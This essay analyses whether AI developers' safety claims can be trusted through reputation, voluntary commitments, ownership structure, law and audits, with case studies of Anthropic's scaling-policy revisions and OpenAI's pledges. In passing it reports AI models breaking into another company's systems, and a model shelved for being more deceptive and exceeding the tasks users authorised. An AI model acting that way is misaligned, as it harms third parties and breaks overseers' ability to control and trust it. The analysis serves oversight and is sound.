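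A legal minimum standard helps because it limits how much a seller can save by being careless. If the law raised the cost of the carelessly made product to 80, all three premiums would halve.

### How well AI developers fit the conditions

Some failures are easy for outsiders to see. If a developer says that its model refuses to help with hacking, thousands of people will try to prove it wrong, so the probability that a failure is detected, d, is close to 1. For a claim about how staff use the model internally, d may be close to 0 unless someone inside talks or the developer admits a failure. An audit is one way to raise d.

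Developers do admit failures. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic disclosed its own three break-ins days later. The blogger thezvi notes that risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often contain details that are rather embarrassing for the company. These admissions make reputations hard to interpret, because a developer that has published several embarrassing findings may be more careful than one that has published none, which may simply not have looked. If customers punish every admission equally, they give developers a reason to look less hard for failures.

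The failure also has to be traceable to one company. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers can't tell whose product failed, the whole industry suffers, so each firm has less reason to take care. Logs can link a break-in to a particular model, but investigators might never learn which chatbot, if any, helped someone make a weapon.

Reputation is a weaker incentive when discovery is delayed, even if discovery is certain. Shapiro (1982) argues in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that reputations work imperfectly because they reward quality only after a lag. In AI, a developer may have replaced a model several times by the time a subtle flaw comes to light. David Robinson, for example, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in autumn 2026, oversaw reports on 12 major launches in three and a half years at the company.

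If a developer thinks that being first to build a self-improving system would settle the race, g rises from 30 to something closer to the value of the whole market. V also shrinks, because the winner may not need anyone's good opinion afterwards. The belief can have this effect even if it is wrong. On the other hand, a company preparing to sell shares could lose a great deal from a scandal. Newsit reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion and was stressing responsible development to attract investors. That gives it a strong reason to avoid exposure, but a reason to be honest only where exposure is likely.

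Finally, the people a developer harms must be able to punish it. Customers can leave, recruits can go elsewhere and investors can sell. The organisations whose systems the models broke into had none of these options unless they were also customers, and would have had to rely on courts, governments or publicity. Customers also need a better developer to switch to. Coxon charged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and a customer who believes that has little reason to switch from one to the other. After a large enough catastrophe, there may be no functioning market through which to punish a developer.

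Together, these conditions encourage developers to be honest about failures that customers can quickly see for themselves. They give much weaker support to claims about internal practice or the risk of catastrophe.

### Why a good record wears thin

Even a well-earned reputation may not last. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) considers a long-lived player who might be one of two types. One type always acts in the same admirable way, while the other does whatever best serves its own interests. Other players see only a noisy signal of the long-lived player's actions.

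Suppose a careful developer has an embarrassing incident in 5% of months and a careless one in 10%. After an incident, an observer who was 50% confident that the developer was careful should drop to 33%, while one who was 99% confident should drop only to about 98%. A developer with a better reputation loses less from one more incident, so it has more temptation to relax a little. But if it keeps relaxing, it will have incidents twice as often, and observers will eventually notice.

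Cripps and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of their model, the other players eventually learn which type they are facing, provided the admirable behaviour is something an opportunist would not choose for its own sake. Before then, an opportunist can profit from a good name for a long time. With perfect monitoring, by contrast, a reputation could last indefinitely, because a single lapse would reveal the player's type. They suggest that lasting reputations need some continuing source of doubt about what the player is like. A change of leadership or a stock market listing might renew that doubt about a developer, giving it a reason to prove itself again.

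In the model, there is a steady flow of signals to learn from, but catastrophes provide almost none. If eight developers had each worked for five years without causing a catastrophe, those 40 developer-years would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk as high as about 7% per developer per year.

The calculation also generously assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. Outsiders can learn hardly anything about stronger models from a record built on models too weak to cause a catastrophe. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes, similarly says that safety practices that worked a year ago, for models with 2025 levels of ability, are no longer enough to prevent serious incidents.

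### The race to the top

Dario Amodei thinks reputation can improve a whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When a candidate accepts, he asks: "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". He says that after a few candidates have done so, rival companies nearly always start to take X more seriously, and that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

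The mechanism is plausible because good researchers are scarce, so losing them hurts a company quickly, and they understand the technology better than most customers. Coxon's career is partly an example. According to Newsit, he left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because Anthropic was known for emphasizing safety. At least one practice also seems to have spread. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. OpenAI then made the same promise, although thezvi complains that neither has fully kept it.

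It is hard to say how strong the effect is. Amodei gives no figures, and a rival might copy a practice because of government pressure or simply because it is a good idea. Thezvi points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may cite X whether or not they care about it. The company they turned down then gets a false impression of how much X matters. Thezvi thinks the results are usually good anyway.

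Recruits can reward a company only for practices they know about. A candidate can see whether a company publishes risk reports, but probably won't learn whether its internal monitoring works until after starting the job. Competition for recruits should therefore spread publicly visible practices faster than those only employees can see.

A more basic disagreement is about the downside of staying in front. Amodei accepts that there is "a real tension" because the race to the top works better for the leading company, but being ahead also speeds up the field. Thezvi argues that Anthropic is in effect running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing others into both. That is a bad trade-off if the "top" is still far from safe enough, particularly since Amodei says a company can also pull others upward from behind, though with less force. Amodei answers that he believes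 AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or why he expects that Anthropic would notice if it couldn't.

Amodei does not offer reputation as a complete solution. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he writes that nobody should rely solely on large tech companies to regulate themselves.

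### Anthropic's mixed record

Anthropic is a useful test case because it has staked so much on its reputation for safety. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, Nathan Calvin lists nine things that fit badly with that reputation. They include $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law. Another is a letter to Congress in which Anthropic described the break-ins as the result of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", a claim the company later walked back.

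Amodei replies with a list of decisions that lost Anthropic money or goodwill. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were ready. Until then it offered them only to selected partners for defensive work, and he thinks this gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. Anthropic also backed SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and it refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. He calls several items on Calvin's list ordinary business, and concedes that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the letter better.

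A sacrifice is evidence that a company is careful only to the extent that a purely commercial company would not have made it. Suppose a careful company would have had an 80% chance of delaying Mythos, and a commercial one, afraid of being blamed for a hacking disaster, a 40% chance. An observer who began at even odds should then be 67% confident that Anthropic is careful after seeing the delay. Amodei admits that someone could find an ulterior motive for each decision on his list. Thezvi doubts that any of them was a scheme and agrees that the sacrifices were substantial, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice.

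Other critics go further and call Anthropic untrustworthy. They say that at least two early investors came away believing the company would not push the frontier of AI, and that in 2024 it released a model that, by its own account, pushed the frontier. They also accuse it of lobbying against strong regulation while claiming to support it. Their complaint about severance agreements bears directly on how reputations form. They say that, until a public complaint in July 2024, some of these agreements barred former employees from criticising the company and from revealing that they had agreed to this.

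Some readers of these charges object that calling a company "untrustworthy" means little without comparing it with other AI developers or with companies in general. Developers sometimes have to change their plans, and doing so does not prove deceit. Others reply that intent does not matter if the question is whether the company will keep its word when that becomes expensive.

Both sides have a point, because people use reputations for different decisions. As Thezvi summarizes it, a company can be the best available and still not good enough for the moment. A hospital choosing between two developers needs to know which is more careful, and Anthropic could do well on that test even if every charge against it were true. A government deciding whether anyone should build a superintelligent system needs to know whether the most careful developer is careful enough.

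Critics also dispute whether distrust is inevitable. They argue that in financial auditing and some safety-critical industries, a firm that loses its reputation for care soon goes bankrupt, and customers would look irresponsible for using a less trustworthy firm. AI could in principle work the same way. For now, customers mostly have no developer with such a reputation to switch to, so no developer loses much by falling short of that standard.

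### What departing staff disclosed in 2026

Insiders can see failures that customers can't, so they can raise the chance of discovery. If each person who knows about a lie has a 5% chance of exposing it, and they act independently, eight such people bring the chance of exposure to just over one third. That is enough to deter the lie in the first row of the table. But insiders will not act independently, since they share an employer, friends and often a financial interest in the company's success. They also can't expose a problem that nobody inside has noticed.

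Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. On September 8 he announced his resignation on X and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He also said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

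*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in reply that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said he believes Anthropic is trying its best, but that it does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. ASCII.jp's *「AIが全人類を死なせる可能性」Anthropicの研究者から警告相次ぐ* includes the post in English. The "low" rating in Anthropic's August risk report covers the company's own models at the time, while Hubinger's estimate covers everything the industry might build in ten years, so the two do not contradict each other. But a reader who saw only the rating would get a much more reassuring picture than Hubinger gave.

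Robinson's complaints were closer to ordinary engineering concerns. In an essay for The Atlantic in early October, he wrote that OpenAI's culture was broken. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there who had worked on aircraft safety or run nuclear reactors. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, his main argument is that releasing systems and then fixing the problems makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

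OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had some evidence for this, because it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after the model did badly in alignment tests. Within the company, Achiam called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct".

Both men mostly offered their judgement, and neither revealed a hidden disaster or showed that a particular published safety claim was false. Their judgement still has some value, because both had seen far more than outsiders have, and Robinson had overseen the documents that outsiders rely on. Disgruntled employees may exaggerate, and Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak was his alone. Some people on X suspected that Coxon's posts were part of a campaign for regulation, but ASCII.jp found no independent evidence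 that a political group had organised them.

The two are also hard to dismiss as hostile to their employers. Coxon told reporters that he thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere. According to Newsit, he believes no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans across a wide range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. If he is right, a developer could deserve its good reputation and still be unable to make its safety claims true.

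### What scorecards can see

Few customers have time to follow resignations and read long risk reports. Scorecards condense some of the public evidence into a grade, which brings the market a little closer to the one Klein and Leffler imagined, where every buyer hears about every failure.

In July 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, such as whether they test with third parties and say how often they evaluate their models. A score of 0% meant the framework did not mention a measure, and 100% meant exemplary implementation. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that no company, including Anthropic, came close to strong risk management. The Future of Life Institute, a California nonprofit, published a separate analysis the same day and rated the major companies' handling of safety as poor or merely adequate.

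In October 2024, SaferAI gave Google DeepMind twice Meta's score, but by July 2025 Meta had overtaken it. SaferAI graded published frameworks, which a company can rewrite much faster than it can change how thousands of people work, so Meta's practices may or may not have improved as much as its score. DeepMind objected that the report did not take all of its safety efforts into account, and the report probably missed some of every other company's efforts too.

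Grading documents is still useful. SaferAI's chief executive, Siméon Campos, said that at first the companies weren't even writing down their plans, and outsiders can't hold a company to a plan it hasn't published. A low grade is fairly informative, since writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. A high grade is less informative because published documents can leave out important failures. For example, no grader could have learned from Anthropic's published framework that its bioweapon filters were missing.

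## How commitments support a safety claim

A developer's past conduct is weak evidence of what it will do when a dangerous model is nearly finished and a rival is a month behind. Developers make promises to reassure people about how they will act then. Some of these promises are much more credible than others, depending on what the developer would lose by breaking them and who can rewrite them.

### Why a bare promise tells outsiders little

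The economist Thomas Schelling explained the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a kidnapper who loses his nerve. He would like to free his victim, and the victim would gladly promise not to identify him, but once free the victim would have no reason to keep quiet. Both of them know this, so the promise is useless. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to a shameful act or commit one in front of the kidnapper. Because the kidnapper could then expose him if he talked, the victim would have a reason to keep his promise, and the kidnapper could more safely let him go.

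Schelling thought the same applied to companies. The "right" to be sued helps a company borrow money, even though it sounds like a burden, because few people would lend to a company that nobody could sue.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can show that it means what it says. It can tie its hands by arranging to face a penalty only if it backs down, as when a leader makes a public threat and voters would punish a retreat. Or it can sink costs by spending money at once, whatever happens later, as when it mobilises troops. Sunk costs show how much a government cares, but once the money is spent, they give it no extra reason to follow through. Tied hands do give it a reason, but the penalty still applies if circumstances change.

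Suppose a promise to pause development at a given level of danger would earn a developer $2 billion in goodwill. A careful developer sees a 5% chance that it will break the promise, and an opportunistic one sees a 60% chance. If breaking it costs nothing, both will make the promise, and outsiders can't use it to tell them apart. If breaking it costs $10 billion, the promise has an expected cost of $0.5 billion for the careful developer and $6 billion for the opportunistic one, so only the careful developer makes it.

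Breaking a promise must also be worse for the developer than keeping it, or the developer may accept the penalty and carry on. And someone has to notice the breach, a condition that also limits reputation as a guarantee of honesty.

Developers use at least five devices to make promises, and most of them combine some sunk cost with some tying of hands.

| Device | Cost paid at once | Cost of breaking the promise | Who can change it |
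|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Almost none | Bad publicity, if anyone notices | The developer |
| Safety framework | Staff time, testing, safeguards | Bad publicity, objections from staff | The developer's board |
| Ownership structure | Some control or money | A fight over who runs the company | Whoever can amend the company's rules |
| Contract | Whatever the developer concedes | Damages, or losing the deal | Both parties together |
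| Law | Compliance | Fines and lawsuits | Legislators |

A developer that makes a pledge or publishes a framework can also cancel it, a weakness that contracts avoid. A reader of one of thezvi's posts suggested a contract under which Anthropic would sell OpenAI an option to swap two OpenAI shares and $1,000 for one Anthropic share. If Anthropic then broke a promise to slow down and pulled far ahead, OpenAI could use the option to take part of the gain. No frontier developer is known to have signed such a contract.

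### What happened to the promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, ranging from testing models for dangerous abilities to research on cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each of the 16 companies on them, using evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest.

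The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The paper's abstract gives the average score there as 17%, while its results section gives 22.9%. The higher figure cannot be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met more than two of the three indicators, so the average could not exceed 21%. Companies scored next lowest on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34.4% and eight companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

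These scores can't be read as the share of promises that companies kept, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep security details private. Some points were also easy to get. Every company earned one for reporting what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Watermarking scored highest, at 92.2%, partly because companies without audio or image models got the points automatically.

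The scores also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 44.6%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. One would expect this when breaking a promise carries no penalty, since companies that already planned to do what they promised give up the least by making it.

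The next round of commitments was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February, and four more joined later. The companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. It is easy to check whether a company published a framework on time. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 12 companies with a framework by March 2026, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had none more than a year after the deadline. It is much harder to check whether a company would refuse to build a model, and so far no signatory has publicly declared that it reached that point.

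In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team responsible had never received anything close to that and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. By then the team's two leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had been struggling for computing power.

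The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it was worded as a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, that amount would be about 1% of what it had four years later. OpenAI also published no running total of the computing power it had provided, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only because insiders talked.

### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

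Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the most ambitious of these promises, and the company advertised it that way. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on a British government proposal, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last text to contain the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy set a series of capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a specified level of protection, such as ASL-3, the third level. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make biological or chemical weapons.

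If the protections were not ready, Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer could approve a stopgap that gave the same assurance. If no stopgap could give that assurance, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the missing protections were against theft, delete its weights. It would monitor the abilities of models still in training and pause training if one became as capable as the model it could not yet secure. It promised to rehearse for such pauses.

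An escape clause in a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund note that the 2023 version had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", so the exception had already widened once.

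Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever others do from a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes of the recommended measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." They now include security strong enough to resist most state-backed thieves, though existing protections stayed in place.

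Two new kinds of document partly replace the old promise. One is the risk report, due every three to six months. The other is a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments" and will grade itself against them.

Anthropic still commits to delaying in two situations, and only for models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can show its risks are contained, it will delay until it can do the same. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

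That concession matters because version 3 reversed the default. If Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing, version 3 leaves it free to proceed, whereas version 2.2 kept the stricter rule in force.

### The company's reasons and the critics' charge

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave unclear results, partly because stronger models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, since the research organisation RAND had called the highest grade of security "currently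 not possible" in a study.

The argument behind all three was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping training would not help anyone.

Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that its models hadn't reached a threshold. Anthropic made that judgement itself, and reaching a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a flaw, but having somebody else make the judgement would also have fixed it.

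Critics mainly object that people had relied on the promise. thezvi argues that many people who worried about AI saw the policy as a compromise and accepted that Anthropic would build powerful models because it had agreed to stop if it could not make them safe. Some employees had encouraged that reading. Evan Hubinger, for example, had predicted a substantial chance that the policy would force a pause at some point. A prediction market on that question fell to about 0% after the change. thezvi argues that if employees like Hubinger had misunderstood the policy, Anthropic benefited from the misunderstanding and did not correct it.

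Thezvi argues that breaking a commitment does harm even when the breach is justified, including by making it harder for developers to believe one another in future. Thezvi does not argue that Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would, and gives it credit for announcing the change before any pause fell due. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, objected to people treating it as a set of hard commitments. Thezvi replies that the policy worked through people treating it that way, because the only penalty for breaking it was that they would get angry.

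That penalty turned out to be small. Anthropic got critical headlines, but the valuation it sought later in the year does not suggest much lasting damage.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think openly dropping a promise is better than keeping it on paper and then invoking the escape clause. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the risk reports.

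### When a revision is learning and when it is default

A developer shouldn't have to keep following a safety rule that it has discovered to be useless. But a developer that just wants to escape a promise will also say it has learned that the rule is useless, so outsiders need a way to tell the difference.

Anthropic's earlier policy revisions include both easy and hard cases. In October 2024 it admitted finishing one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). It explained that the short deadline had produced rushed tests. This looks like learning, because Anthropic gained little by missing the deadline and disclosed the lapse itself.

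Version 2.2 is harder to judge. It took effect on May 14, 2025, and relaxed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. That same month, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards. That may well be true, but it reached this conclusion just as the old rule was about to apply. Two months earlier, it had also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticised the company that May over a promise of this kind.

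Version 3 reflects both learning and default. Anthropic does seem to have learned how ambiguous its thresholds were, which it could find out only by running the tests. But it can hardly have learned in 2026 that competitors might not pause, because its escape clause had provided for that since 2023. The promise was meant to hold when competition made pausing expensive, so citing competition as the reason to withdraw it looks more like default, even if Anthropic is right that a pause would do no good.

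A company that had learned only that its thresholds were bad could have replaced them and kept a duty to stop. It could also have made another commitment that would damage the company if broken. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or investment for the safety goals, or requiring board approval to release any model above a certain level of ability.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, strengthening some commitments and weakening others. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders, the power to demand an external review of a risk report and to veto the choice of reviewer. By July, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it had added that it "would strongly consider" pausing even in situations the policy does not cover. But the July version also guarantees that fully unredacted risk reports will go to at least 200 employees, rather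 than to all staff with regular clearance. This matters because version 3 relies on employees to object if the public version of a report leaves out too much.

### What OpenAI gave up by shelving GPT-6.1

Conduct can be more convincing than a promise because the developer has already given something up. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after poor alignment tests, although the model had been due out in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that it fell short of company standards, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users authorised.

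In Fearon's terms, shelving the model was a sunk cost. OpenAI had paid to train it and gave up the sales, and cannot recover either by behaving badly later. The decision is also evidence that OpenAI's internal standards can stop a release, which a published framework alone could not have shown.

Shelving the model is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and two OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems that summer, so a company interested only in profit might have shelved it too. The cost was also limited, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Withholding a model that customers would have loved, because of a risk they could not see, would be stronger evidence.

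Shelving one model does not oblige OpenAI to shelve the next. The same is true of Anthropic's delay of Mythos and the other sacrifices on Dario Amodei's list.

### Whom Anthropic's ownership structure binds

A company can also change who makes its decisions. Anthropic described its arrangements when it filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. According to Fortune (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

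Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and doing so will not reduce their voting power. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

This structure mainly binds the new shareholders. They can sell their shares, but they can't replace the board with one that would put profit first. That removes one source of pressure to break some safety promises. A founder who has given away most of a fortune also has less to gain personally from a risky release.

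The structure does much less to bind the founders. Anthropic can still build or release almost anything if the founders and a board mostly chosen by the trust agree. Because the structure keeps these people in charge, it should be reassuring to outsiders who trust them and rather alarming to anyone who worries that they are too eager to stay ahead.

The trust could in principle restrain the founders, but its record on the pause is not encouraging. Under version 2.2, the board had to consult the trust before approving any change to the policy, and the board approved version 3. The trust has since gained real powers, including the right to approve or reject a risk report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous. This is a useful check if the trustees are willing to say no, but outsiders have not yet seen them do so.

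### How law changes the cost of breaking a promise

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has attached penalties to some of these promises. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

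New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million roughly every ten minutes, so a fine of that size would not deter it from breaking a promise that was holding up an important release. An official finding that it had lied about safety could hurt it far more, by alarming customers and investors and giving others grounds to sue.

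SB 53 penalises a developer for secretly breaking its framework, but not for changing it. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Anthropic could therefore have legally replaced version 2.2 with version 3, even if the law had covered all of version 2.2.

Penalties can also lead developers to promise less. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Nathan Calvin, in the exchange that thezvi reproduces, calls the compliance framework the weaker of the two and complains that it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei cites flexibility in defence, as he did for version 3. The separation makes sense for the company, since a lawyer would hardly advise it to put an ambitious goal in a document that the attorney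 general can enforce. For outsiders, this means the legally enforceable promises may be the least demanding ones.

General laws against deception carry larger penalties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against US companies that mislead consumers, including about their own practices. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion for violating an earlier FTC order against misleading users about privacy. People who buy Anthropic's shares can also sue over materially false statements in its stock market filing, which is close to Schelling's right to be sued. But deception law works best against false statements of fact, such as a claim that certain filters cover every user. It is much less useful against a company that said it would "strive" to do something, or that sincerely made a promise and later changed its mind.

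### What the White House Accord adds

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The two-page text calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

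- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Under the table above, it counts as a public pledge, but its audience includes a president who can retaliate against a company that embarrasses him. That could give companies a strong incentive to comply, but it depends on his continued interest, and nobody can predict which breaches he would punish.

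It does improve on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because anyone can tell whether a company has hired an auditor if the company names one. Wang and colleagues found the earlier commitments too vague to score without inventing criteria. The White House has since added deadlines. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), the companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

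The companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled the minimum standards, so a company could meet the first deadline by hiring a lenient auditor on restrictive terms. Each auditor will report to a committee of the company's own board, so the public may learn that an audit took place without learning what it found.

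## How verification supports a safety claim

The White House Accord calls for an outside auditor at each company, but an audit's usefulness depends on what the auditor can find out. In April 2020, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, when AI companies were issuing ethical principles so vague that nobody could tell whether a company had broken them. They urged developers to make claims that evidence could contradict, and proposed ten ways to make such claims easier to check. Some were institutional, such as outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and sharing information about incidents. Others involved software and hardware, such as keeping records of how developers build a system and measuring precisely how much computing power a project uses.

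Some of these ideas have since become law or common practice. California, for example, now requires reporting of serious incidents. Precise measurement of computing power could have revealed much sooner that OpenAI was falling short of its pledge to alignment research.

### Checking one claim from start to finish

Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters are a useful example because the right answer is now known. Suppose an auditor had set out in April 2026 to check whether the classifiers covered Claude's users. The auditor would first have had to replace a vague claim like "Our safeguards prevent misuse", which is compatible with almost any finding, with a precise one like "The classifiers screened every conversation in the past year". A single missed conversation would make the precise claim false.

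Next, before seeing any results, the auditor decides what would count against the claim, since a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. Anthropic has sometimes skipped this step with harder claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, criticises Anthropic for never saying how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would point to dangerous goals.

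The auditor then needs access to the right records. The conversations that the classifiers flagged would have looked fine, because the classifiers kept no such record for Anthropic's contractors. The auditor would have needed a list of all conversations from another source to compare with the classifiers' own records. For other claims, Brundage and colleagues (2026) think auditors may need to interview staff and see a model's internals, how the company trains it, how the company allocates computing power, and the records of its decisions.

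The test could use a random sample of conversations. If the classifiers had missed 5% of conversations, a sample of 100 would have had a 99.4% chance of including at least one of those missed. If they had missed one in 1,000, the chance would have been less than 10%. An auditor who thought to sample each type of account separately would have been much more likely to find the failure, because it affected nearly all of one type and none of the others.

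Tests of a model's behaviour are harder to design. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports advice that Anthropic published in November 2026. Results can change with small choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals but fail people in a crisis. A model may also handle a user's first message well and the fifth badly. Anthropic recommends comparing automated graders with human experts, and recording the set-up so that others can repeat the test.

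A gap in the classifiers' records would have shown that the claim was false, but not that anyone had misused Claude. A clean sample would have supported the claim only for the accounts and dates it covered. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating one component as the whole system, and point out that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its products. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when any of them stops holding.

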